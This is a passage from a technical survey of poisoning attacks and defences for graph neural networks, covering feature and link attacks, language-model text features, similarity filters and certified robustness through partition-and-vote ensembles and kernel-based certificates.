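These results are for a model that has already been trained, so they don't by themselves cover poisoning. Mafi and colleagues list their attack as suitable for both stages, but none of their experiments retrains the GCN on the changed features. A poisoning attacker would have to guess $w_1$ before the model's weights exist. This might work on Cora-ML and PubMed, where changes computed on a GCN did almost exactly as much damage to four other architectures. On Cora and Citeseer, they did only 20 to 73 percent as much. Retraining could also undo some of the damage, since a new model might learn to give little weight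 to the added pattern, which differs between papers only in size and carries no information about their class.

They also propose a defence that trains the GCN to keep its outputs stable when the features move along this one direction. It raised accuracy on attacked Cora from 16.0 to 41.3 percent and lowered accuracy on the clean graph by half a point. On PubMed the gain was only two points. They did not test the defence against attacks that use other directions.

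### Filters fail when the features are noisy too

An attacker who can change node features can easily mislead a filter that relies on them. If two papers use 20 words each and share none, GCN-Jaccard deletes a link between them. Replacing two words in one paper with two from the other raises their Jaccard similarity to 2/38, or 0.053, which is enough to keep the link at a threshold of 0.05. The same swap can also remove words that the paper shared with a genuine neighbour, causing GCN-Jaccard to delete that link.

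*Self-Guided Robust Graph Structure Refinement* tested a cruder version of this threat by adding random Gaussian noise to the features, at a level the paper gives as 50 percent, after Metattack had changed 25 percent of the links. The table shows accuracy on Cora in percent.

| Model | Clean | Links attacked | Links attacked, features noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention network, undefended | 85.4 | 62.6 | 56.5 |
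| SLAPS | 75.1 | 75.0 | 49.2 |
| Pro-GNN | 82.9 | 70.7 | 47.7 |
| STABLE | 85.1 | 79.0 | 52.2 |
| RSGNN | 85.1 | 81.8 | 65.7 |
| SG-GSR | 85.5 | 83.1 | 67.6 |

STABLE beat the undefended network by 16 points when only the links were false, but did 4 points worse when the features were noisy too. SLAPS, which ignores the given links, lost 26 points. Relying on the features instead of the links is therefore no longer safe.

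SG-GSR held up best, mostly because of the links it adds and its separate treatment of nodes with few links. With noisy features, training on the trusted subgraph that its filter selects gave only two of the 11 points it gained over the undefended network. With clean features, that step gave most of the gain. RSGNN came second, although it also relies on features, using an MLP encoder that places similar nodes close together. Relying on features is evidently not enough to predict which defence will fail.

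The noise lowered SG-GSR's score by 19 points on nodes with few links and 11 points on nodes with many, as one would expect if averaging over more neighbours cancels more of the noise. On a graph of Amazon products, the score fell by only two points. Against Nettack with noisy features on PubMed, Elastic GNN scored 78.1 percent and SG-GSR 75.8 percent, so SG-GSR is not always the best choice.

Random noise isn't aimed at any defence, so an attacker who chose feature changes to get particular links past a filter could probably do more damage with fewer changes.

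### Graphs whose nodes carry text

Cora's word columns only roughly indicate what each paper is about. A language model can replace them with an embedding, a vector that reflects the meaning of the title and abstract, for a graph neural network to use as features. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, built 24 such models by combining eight ways of computing the vectors with three networks: the GCN, a graph attention network and GraphSAGE.

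Two of the eight methods, TAPE and KEA, use GPT-3.5 to write an explanation or extract key terms, and a smaller model then encodes the result as vectors. Three take the vectors directly from a large model, such as LLaMA-2. The other three use smaller models, including E5-Large, which has 300 million parameters. The baseline uses word counts or averaged word vectors.

They trained these models on graphs altered by six link attacks and three text attacks. Nettack, SGA and NAG-R target single nodes. Metattack, PGA and DICE lower overall accuracy, which DICE does by deleting links within classes and adding links between them. The text attacks introduce typos, replace words or paraphrase whole sentences. They change only the texts of the training nodes, which make up a tenth of each graph. The graphs were Cora, PubMed, a sample of 12,011 Amazon products, and a sample of 13,167 computer science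 papers from Tape-arxiv23, all from 2023 or later. Many of the language models were trained before those papers existed.

The next table shows a GCN's accuracy in percent. Metattack changed 20 percent of the links, and "both" adds the sentence-level text attack.

| Graph | Simple features: clean | Links | Both | E5-Large: clean | Links | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 84.4 | 80.6 | 80.3 |
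| PubMed | 86.2 | 74.1 | 73.4 | 93.1 | 84.7 | 77.1 |
| Amazon products | 66.0 | 63.8 | 62.2 | 85.0 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Tape-arxiv23 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 49.1 | 73.1 | 70.0 | 65.5 |

With E5-Large vectors, the GCN started higher than with simple features on every graph and lost fewer points to the link attack. Other encoders did less well. On PubMed, the GCN with LLaMA-2 vectors fell to 73.1 percent, a point below the GCN with simple features, and on Cora the GCN with ModernBERT vectors also ended below the one with simple features. Better text features usually help against false links, but using a language model doesn't guarantee an improvement.

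The choice of graph neural network sometimes mattered more than the choice of encoder. With five changes per target, SGA cut the GCN's accuracy on Tape-arxiv23 from 68.5 to 24.8 percent with simple features, and from 77.8 to 44.2 percent with E5-Large. Under the same attack, GraphSAGE scored 61.0 percent with simple features and 73.6 percent with TAPE's vectors. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own vector separate from the average of its neighbours, so false neighbours cannot dilute it. The GCN's losses are more serious because all the targets had more than 10 links, and such nodes are normally the hardest to attack.

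Text attacks alone did much less harm. With simple features, they never lowered a model's accuracy by more than 8 percent, while Metattack lowered it by up to 15 percent. The text attacks also left the test papers' own texts intact, whereas Metattack could change links anywhere.

Combining the sentence-level attack with Metattack does more damage than the sum of their separate effects, at least with language-model features. On PubMed, the GCN with E5-Large lost 4.3 points under the sentence-level attack alone, 8.4 under Metattack alone and 16.0 under both. With simple features, the combined loss was about the sum of the two. Ma, Wang and Yan only applied one attack after the other, and an attacker who planned the two together might do more damage.

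### Deleting links with language-model embeddings

Ma, Wang and Yan also tested a purification defence, which is the familiar similarity filter with a threshold on the cosine similarity of the embeddings. With TAPE's vectors, a GCN trained on the purified graphs reached these accuracies:

| Graph | Clean | Metattack, no filter | Metattack, filtered | DICE, no filter | DICE, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
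| Cora | 81.7 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 70.8 | 71.7 |
| PubMed | 93.1 | 84.9 | 94.2 | 85.7 | 94.2 |
| Amazon products | 85.9 | 84.3 | 86.3 | 81.0 | 84.9 |
| Tape-arxiv23 | 74.5 | 71.3 | 74.9 | 67.1 | 74.7 |

In these tests, the DICE attack was allowed to change up to 40 percent of the links. The filter raised accuracy on PubMed and Tape-arxiv23 to slightly above its level before the attacks, but had almost no effect on Cora.

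The filtered scores on PubMed were 94.23, 94.21 and 94.20 percent under Metattack, DICE and PGA, three quite different attacks. Scores this close suggest that the classifier relied mainly on the text, with few influential links left. This is plausible because 92 percent of a PubMed paper's nearest neighbours by TAPE embedding share its class, compared with 76 percent for simple features. Filtering on such embeddings comes close to deleting every link between papers that a text classifier would put in different classes. The study didn't test the embeddings without any links, so it doesn't show whether the repaired graph contributed anything.

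The comparison with other defences is also weak. The two alternatives, RGCN and SimpGCN, appear to have started from simple features. SimpGCN scored 42.9 percent on the attacked Cora graph, 32 points below the undefended GCN, and bad settings may explain that score. The study did not test an attack adapted to the filter. An attacker with a similar encoder could evade the filter by adding links only between papers whose vectors pass the threshold, and attacks of this kind defeated GCN-Jaccard.

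### Language models as classifiers and judges

A language model can also classify a node itself, from a prompt that contains the node's text and its neighbours' texts. In *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025) compared such models with ordinary and robust graph networks on ten datasets of academic papers, Wikipedia pages, social media users and products. To poison the graphs, they changed 30 percent of the links using a rule much like DICE that favours training nodes. In a separate test, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the texts of 80 percent of the training nodes to look like other classes, without changing the labels.

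Fine-tuned language models resisted false links well when the attack came after training, but they performed notably worse when trained on the altered graph. Under text poisoning, the model that reads neighbours' texts lost 25 percent of its accuracy on Citeseer, and most graph networks lost 5 to 10 percent. A graph network can still learn from the unaltered texts around a rewritten node, whereas a language model trains on examples whose text now contradicts their label.

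Lei and colleagues describe a trade-off between robustness to link attacks and robustness to text attacks. Models that rely on text, including filters such as GNNGuard, resist link attacks but do badly when the text changes, while plain GCNs show the opposite pattern. With RoBERTa embeddings, GNNGuard was among the best models against link attacks made after training. When a word-replacement attack had access to the victim's text encoder, GNNGuard scored 49.6 percent on Cora and the GCN scored 57.3. RGCN, which gave no protection against false links in Ngo and colleagues' tests, scored 76.3.

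Their own method, SFT-auto, is designed to handle both cases. They fine-tune a language model on three kinds of example: ordinary nodes, nodes whose text comes from another class and which carry the label "text attacked", and nodes with no text. At prediction time, when a node is flagged as attacked, the model classifies it using only its neighbours. SFT-auto was more consistent across the two kinds of attack than the other models. However, its attacked training examples closely resemble the test attack, in which texts also imitated another class, so its detector may do worse against subtler edits.

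SFT-auto uses a simpler check for links, which the language model doesn't judge. It flags a node if its embedding has a cosine similarity below 0.5 with more than half of its neighbours, and then drops the dissimilar neighbours. A few false links among many genuine ones would not trigger the flag.

Other defences do use a language model to adjust or rebuild the graph before an ordinary graph network learns from it. Lei and colleagues name GraphEdit, RLLMGNN and LangGSL as examples, and object that these methods remain tied to the graph network and limit how text and links can interact. The number of questions put to the language model is another constraint. Judging the existing links takes one question per link, but looking for missing ones takes one per pair of nodes, which means millions even on Cora. The language model also reads texts that an attacker may have rewritten, and a false link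 between two papers on neighbouring topics can look reasonable to any reader.

### Conflicting results and label leakage

Ma, Wang and Yan found poisoned text a minor threat, while Lei and colleagues found that it seriously damaged language models. Both studies changed roughly a tenth of the nodes, so the number of nodes changed doesn't explain the difference. Ma, Wang and Yan preserved the meaning of the texts they edited and kept a graph network as the classifier, whereas Lei and colleagues replaced the meaning and used language models to classify.

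How well meaning-preserving attacks work also depends on the encoder. Lei and colleagues ran one such attack, TextFooler, against a trained GCN on Cora. The GCN scored 57.3 percent when the attacker and the victim used the same encoder, but 85.3 percent when the victim used word counts instead and 87.4 percent when it used RoBERTa. Text attacks may therefore look weaker than they are when the edits are made without knowledge of the victim's encoder.

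Studies also disagree about Metattack's strength. For a GCN on Cora at 20 percent, Li and colleagues measured a loss of 23 points, and Ma, Wang and Yan measured a loss of six. Lei and colleagues left Metattack out of their main comparison because it does little harm to models that use validation nodes to decide when to stop training. In their test on Cora, such a GCN had 77.9 percent accuracy under Metattack and 70.3 percent under their preferred attack. On Citeseer, however, Metattack did more harm, with accuracy of 68.8 percent compared with 70.6 percent under their preferred attack.

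Label leakage could explain part of the advantage of language models. Their training text probably included papers from Cora and PubMed, and perhaps the papers' topics. If an encoder has in effect memorised a paper's topic, its vector for that paper contains the label even if an attacker adds false links, and the model would appear robust.

Ma, Wang and Yan tested the effect of leakage by fine-tuning E5-Large on Tape-arxiv23 with between 0 and 100 percent of the training data taken from the test set. More overlap raised accuracy under attack, but the relative loss of accuracy stayed about the same, and the advantage over simple features persisted with no overlap. The experiment did not test leakage from the text on which the model was originally trained.

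The older encoders give better evidence on the second kind. GPT-3.5's training data end in September 2021, and E5-Large dates from 2022, so neither can have been trained on papers from 2023. On Tape-arxiv23 under Metattack, the GCN with TAPE's vectors, which rely on GPT-3.5, still scored 20 points higher than the GCN with simple features, a gap that leakage cannot explain. Leakage could still have inflated results on the older graphs, where simple features compared less well in relative loss than on Tape-arxiv23. Three of the eight encoders date from 2024 and may have been trained on the newer papers too.

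## Mathematical guarantees against poisoning

A certificate proves that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction, which sets a lower limit on the model's robustness. An attack can only set an upper limit. For example, if an attack flips a paper's predicted class by changing 40 links, and a certificate covers up to 15 changes, the smallest number of changes that would flip it is between 16 and 40.

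Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test nodes that a model classifies correctly and whose predictions provably stay the same under any attack within a given budget. The soft median's breakdown point is also proven, but it concerns only one averaging step and doesn't guarantee that any prediction will stay the same.

### Partition and vote

The leading method for guaranteeing predictions against poisoning comes from image classification. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training images into parts, trains one model on each part and combines the models' predictions by vote. An attacker who inserts or deletes one image changes only one part, and so at most one vote. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the method guaranteed the predictions for at least half of the test images against nine insertions or deletions.

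Gosch, Chen and colleagues carried the method over to graphs. To protect against false links, the defender proceeds as follows:

1. Compute a number for every link from the features of its two nodes, using a hash function, a fixed rule whose results look random but are always the same for the same input.
2. Divide that number by the number of parts, $k$, and use the remainder to assign the link to a part.
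3. Train one graph neural network per part, on all the nodes, features and labels but only that part's links.
4. Let all $k$ models vote on each node and take the class with the most votes.

The hash ensures that a link's part doesn't depend on any other link. If the defender numbered the links and assigned them to parts in order, one inserted link could move all the later ones into different parts. Training also has to be deterministic, so that an unchanged part always produces the same vote.

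Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$. The prediction can't change as long as the number of inserted and deleted links, $r$, satisfies

$$r\le\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor .$$

The term $\mathbf 1[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival class $c'$ has a lower number than $c$, and 0 otherwise. It accounts for ties, which go to the class with the lower number.

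Suppose 800 models vote on a paper's topic, with 500 votes for neural networks, 200 for theory and 100 for other topics. In the worst case, every changed link turns a vote for neural networks into a vote for theory, which cuts the lead by two. After 150 changes, the two topics are tied at 350 votes each. If neural networks has the lower class number, it wins the tie and the guarantee covers 150 changes. If theory has the lower number, the formula gives 299/2 rounded down, or 149 changes. Neural networks then still leads by 351 to 349.

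Even a unanimous vote of 800 models guarantees a prediction against at most 400 changes. On Cora-ML, that is 5 percent of the links, the smallest attack budget in most tests with Metattack.

The defender can apply the theorem without a clean graph, because distance between graphs is symmetric. If the vote on a possibly poisoned graph has a margin of 150 and the attacker changed at most 150 links, the clean graph would have given the same class, though that class may be wrong.

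The vote count can also be far too cautious, since it treats a model as lost after a single change to its part. Suppose five models vote 4 to 1 between two classes. The formula guarantees the result against only one change, because two could make the vote 2 to 3. But if it takes three flipped labels to change any one of the four votes, the attacker needs six flips, and the true guarantee is five. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, used the number of flips each model can withstand to compute guarantees on CIFAR-10. With only 10 parts, the median test image tolerated up to 26.5 percent more flipped labels than a plain vote count could guarantee with 1,000 parts. They did not test the method on graphs.

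### Too few links and labels to divide

Guaranteeing predictions against many poisoned changes requires splitting the training data into many parts, and the standard benchmark graphs are too small for this. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each of 1,000 parts still gets 50, whereas Cora-ML has 7,981 links, so each of 800 parts gets only about 10. Those links can involve at most about 20 of the 2,810 papers, so nearly every paper has no neighbours in any given part.

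Gosch, Chen and colleagues found that with more than about 30 parts, a plain ensemble of GCNs was less accurate than an MLP on the clean Cora-ML graph. An MLP ignores the links, so no change to them can affect its predictions. A certified accuracy below the MLP's accuracy is therefore no use against such attacks.

To protect against flipped labels, the defender divides the labels into parts, one for each model, and gives every model all the links. This also leaves each model with few labels. With 30 percent of Cora-ML's papers labelled, each of 80 parts gets about 10 labels for seven topics. The ensemble's accuracy was close to 40 percent, compared with 78.8 percent for one GCN trained on everything.

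### Pseudo-labels and pseudo-links

The remedy of Gosch, Chen and colleagues, called ST-GPA, is to generate extra training data within each part. For labels, it first spreads the known ones along the links:

$$S^{(i+1)}=\alpha\,\hat A\,S^{(i)}+(1-\alpha)\,Y .$$

The matrix $Y$ has a row for every node, with a 1 in the column of its known class and zeros everywhere else. $\hat A$ is the degree-normalised adjacency matrix, and $S$ holds each node's score for each class. Every round passes scores to neighbours and pulls the result back towards the known labels, with $\alpha=0.9$. ST-GPA treats the 50 highest-scoring nodes of each class as if they were labelled. It then trains a graph neural network on the larger set, adds that network's 50 most confident predictions per class, and trains the final model. Spreading the labels first works better because it needs no training, whereas a network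 trained on 10 labels predicts poorly.

For links, ST-GPA trains a first network on the part's few links and all the labels. It then links the pairs of nodes that this network most confidently assigns to the same class, and trains a second network on the result. It can add up to 20 times as many links as the original graph has, which on Cora-ML would be about 160,000 pseudo-links alongside 10 genuine ones.

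These additions don't weaken the guarantee, because each model still learns only from its own part. A false link may lead to thousands of bad pseudo-links, but they all stay in one part, so they can change only one vote.

In a comparison of three types of network, the ensembles with these additions reached clean accuracies of about 80 percent when the labels were divided, 76 percent when the links were divided and 67 percent when both were. The table gives the clean accuracy, in percent, of single models trained without partitioning.

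| Graph | MLP | GCN | APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0 | 78.8 | 85.1 |
| Citeseer | 70.4 | 67.5 | 72.3 |
| Cora | 67.8 | 76.2 | 83.4 |
| PubMed | 73.1 | 83.7 | 87.5 |

APPNP predicts each node's label from its features, then spreads the predictions through the graph with personalised PageRank. An ensemble with 76 percent accuracy starts only two points above the MLP on Cora-ML and eight points above it on Cora. Its certified accuracy falls as the budget grows, and the guarantee against link changes is useful only while that accuracy stays above the MLP's. On Citeseer, the ordinary GCN was already less accurate than the MLP, so there was little advantage to protect.

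The MLP may also be too easy a baseline. With about 10 genuine links per part, each model learns almost entirely from the node features and from links based on its own predictions. The same procedure with no genuine links would be immune to every link attack and might well beat a plain MLP. SLAPS, which also builds its graph from features alone, scored 75 percent on Cora in an earlier test, though with a different split of the nodes. Much of the certified accuracy above the MLP could therefore come from better use of the features.

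### Limits of the voting guarantee

The pseudo-labels and pseudo-links depend on homophily. On synthetic graphs, both the label and the link certificates started to benefit from them when 60 percent of links joined nodes of the same class, and the results were strong only above 70 percent. Cora meets this threshold, but Chameleon and Squirrel are far below it.

Training time grows in proportion to the number of parts. On one graphics card, each part took 1.9 seconds on Cora-ML when ST-GPA added as many pseudo-links as the graph had links, so 800 parts would take about 25 minutes. On ogbn-arxiv each part took 67.8 seconds, or about 15 hours for 800 parts. The method usually adds many more links than that. The link certificate does not scale to graphs of this size, as Gosch, Chen and colleagues concede, but the label certificate does.

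Protection against false links and flipped labels together is even weaker. On the small citation graphs, the defender can use only about 10 parts, and the guarantee hardly covers a single change. The link certificate also assumes that the labels and node features are genuine. An attacker who can edit features can move links from one part to another, because the hash is computed from the features.

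The guarantee applies only to the voting ensemble, not to a GCN trained on the same graph. Nobody knows how much poisoning beyond the guaranteed amount the ensemble could withstand in practice. When Gosch, Chen and colleagues attacked it with links that Meta-PGD had chosen for a GCN, its accuracy barely changed. An attack designed for the ensemble would have to account for the hash and for hundreds of training runs, and they know of no established way to do this.

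### A certificate that does worse than an MLP

A year earlier, *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks with Arbitrary Perturbations* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposed partition and vote for graphs without pseudo-links. One version of PGNNCert, its method, divides the links much as ST-GPA does. The other treats each link as two directed links and puts all the links leaving a node into the same part. An injected node then affects only one part, however many links it has, but an ordinary false link can affect two.

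With 50 parts, Li, Pang and colleagues reported guarantees for up to 25 changes on citation graphs, and accuracies on clean graphs mostly within five points of an ordinary network's. When they attacked the second version on Cora-ML with Metattack, its accuracy was 66.1 percent after 40 changes, which is more changes than its guarantee covered.

Gosch, Chen and colleagues ran PGNNCert's published code on the original data splits, with 60 parts, and found that its certified accuracy was lower than an MLP's accuracy on every graph they tried. On Cora-ML, PGNNCert's certified accuracy at 25 changes was 58.8 percent, while the MLP in the table above scored 74.0 percent.

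Gosch, Chen and colleagues also dispute that the method covers altered features in node classification. Every part contains the features of every node, so changing one labelled paper's words can affect all the models at once, leaving no useful bound on the number of changed votes.

### Certificates for very wide networks

Another kind of certificate covers a single network, provided that it is very wide. As the hidden layers grow, the trained network behaves more and more like a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier that compares a new point with the labelled ones. With two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, the predicted class of node $t$ is the sign of

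$$p_t=\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti},$$

where the sum runs over the $m$ labelled nodes and $y_i$ is the label of node $i$. $Q_{ti}$, the neural tangent kernel, measures how similarly the network's outputs for nodes $t$ and $i$ respond to changes in its weights. Training only has to find the numbers $\alpha_i$.

In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) used this equivalence to certify predictions against flipped labels. An SVM's training problem is convex, so a list of equations and inequalities describes its solution exactly. They substituted that list for the training run in the attacker's two-level problem and rewrote every product of variables as linear constraints. This produced a single problem with linear constraints and some yes-or-no variables, which standard software can solve. The prediction is safe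 if no permitted set of flipped labels changes the sign of $p_t$. Because the method is exact, a failed proof means that a successful attack on the SVM exists.

In *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026), a label-flipping attack on 20 percent of the labels cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network from 82.7 to 53.8 percent. The paper's defence trains against worst-case flips at the nodes that fit their surroundings least, but it has no mathematical guarantee.

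Sabanayagam and colleagues tested their certificate on a reduced Cora-ML with only the two largest topics and 20 labelled papers, so a budget of 5 percent is one flipped label. Certified accuracy with one flip was 79.1 percent for APPNP, 52.8 percent for GraphSAGE and 22.7 percent for the MLP. The MLP is the safe choice against false links, but it was the least robust model against flipped labels because it learns from the labels like any other model and can't use the links to make up for a wrong label.

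Those figures assume that the attacker can flip a different label for each target. But an attacker trying to harm many predictions must choose one poisoned training set for all of them, so Sabanayagam and colleagues also computed a collective certificate on samples of 50 papers. It guaranteed 86.4 percent of a GCN's predictions against one flipped label, 55.6 percent against two and 46.8 percent against three. With four flips, the individual certificates covered no paper, while the collective one still covered more than 40 percent for each network they compared. The GCN's figure didn't fall between four and five flips. Similar plateaus appeared on other graphs, and their cause is unknown.

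The exact method is practical only up to 100 or 200 labels, because its solving time can grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables, and it needs three for each labelled node. Gosch, Chen and colleagues compared it with ST-GPA on a two-class version of Cora-ML. At a budget of 5 percent, certified accuracy was 66.5 percent for ST-GPA and 68.7 percent for the exact method. At 10 percent, it was 36.2 percent for ST-GPA and 32.6 percent for the exact method. ST-GPA's result at 5 percent varied by almost 18 points between runs, so neither method was clearly better.

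Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, had earlier used the same equivalence for altered node features. Changing the features changes the kernel, so they bounded each of its entries from above and below, which makes the certificate valid but not exact. It gave useful guarantees even when the attacker could slightly change the features of every labelled node. Vote counting would give no guarantee in that case, since every part would contain altered data. Graph networks had higher certified accuracy than the MLP in these tests. When the attacker could change only unlabelled nodes, which an MLP never sees in training, most graph networks stayed ahead of the MLP only for small changes. For larger changes, certified accuracy was also well below the accuracy measured under the strongest attack.

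Both certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a network whose narrowest layer has $w$ units, the difference from the SVM is, with high probability, at most of the order of $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$. This expression is 0.52 for 64 units and 0.014 for a million, and the bound multiplies it by an unknown constant. The GCNs in most experiments have 16 or 64 units, so these guarantees hardly apply to them. Neither certificate covers false links.

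### When the prediction ought to change

A certificate proves that a prediction stays the same, which is usually assumed to be the correct outcome. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, using synthetic graphs for which they could calculate each node's most likely class exactly. The graphs follow the same two-class model as Ma and colleagues' analysis of averaging and have about as many links per node as Cora. The probability of a link is 0.63 percent within a class and 0.15 percent between classes, so each link to a known member of a class multiplies the odds for that class by $0.63/0.15=4.2$.

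A node's features are also evidence of its class. If the class means are $K$ standard deviations apart, the features of a typical node multiply the odds for its class by $e^{K^2/2}$. At $K=1$ this factor is about 1.6, much less than the effect of one link. At $K=3$ it is about 90, equivalent to slightly more than three links.

For a node with $K=1$, typical features and two links within its class, the odds are $1.6\times4.2^2$, or about 29 to 1, in favour of its original class. Adding two links to the other class lowers the odds to 1.6 to 1, and adding a third makes the other class more than twice as likely. At that point, a classifier that uses the evidence correctly would change its answer.

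The next table shows the percentage of nodes whose most likely class changed after Gosch, Sturm and colleagues linked them to nodes of the other class.

| Added links per node | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 |
| As many as the node has | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 |
| Two more than the node has | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 |

The last row shows Nettack's usual budget. When node features reveal little about the class, an attack with that budget changes the most likely class of practically every node, so a model that keeps its original prediction is wrong. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues call this over-robustness. At $K=0.5$, with a weak attack, they attributed 30.3 percent of a GCN's measured robustness to it. Spreading the known labels through the graph after the GCN's prediction cut that share to 20.9 percent without lowering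 accuracy. An MLP is the extreme case because it ignores edges.

Whether this matters for a real attack depends on what the links mean. The calculation treats every link as genuine evidence. Forging citations to a paper doesn't change its topic, so a model that ignores them is right. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues consider a different case, in which someone takes over a social media account and tries to stay undetected. The account's new links show that it now belongs to a different kind of user, and a model that never changes its prediction would miss this.

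The experiments altered the links of a newly added node after training, so they don't cover poisoning directly. In these experiments, correcting for over-robustness did not change the ranking of models under strong attacks, but it can change the ranking a great deal under weak ones.

The same problem affects the voting certificates, because their budget covers the whole graph and an attacker can use all of it on one node. A guarantee against 150 changes covers a paper with three genuine links that gains 150 links to another field. The guarantee is valuable if those links were forged, but if they were real, it would mean that the prediction had stayed the same despite overwhelming evidence.

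### What this means for methods that clean the graph

Most refinement defences offer no guarantee about predictions. STABLE's encoder learns from all the links that survive its rough pruning, so one false link can shift every node's vector slightly and alter decisions about links elsewhere in the graph. GCN-Jaccard compares only raw features, so a false link can't affect which others it deletes. But the classifier then trains on all the remaining links, and there is no published bound on how far one of them can move the classifier's weights.

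Partition and vote could supply the missing guarantee if a defender ran a cleaner inside each part, because the theorem holds for any deterministic training procedure that uses only its own part. ST-GPA's procedure comes close to this, since it adds links between nodes that seem to belong together, much as STABLE does. However, a cleaner that mainly deletes links would have few to choose from, with only 10 links per part.

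A fixed filter such as GCN-Jaccard's could also run before the split, as long as the features are genuine. False links that it deletes never reach any model, so they can't change any votes. If an uninformed attacker added 500 links and the filter deleted 400, at most 100 votes could change. This doesn't improve the worst case, in which every false link passes the filter. The filter would also delete genuine links, which are already scarce in every part.
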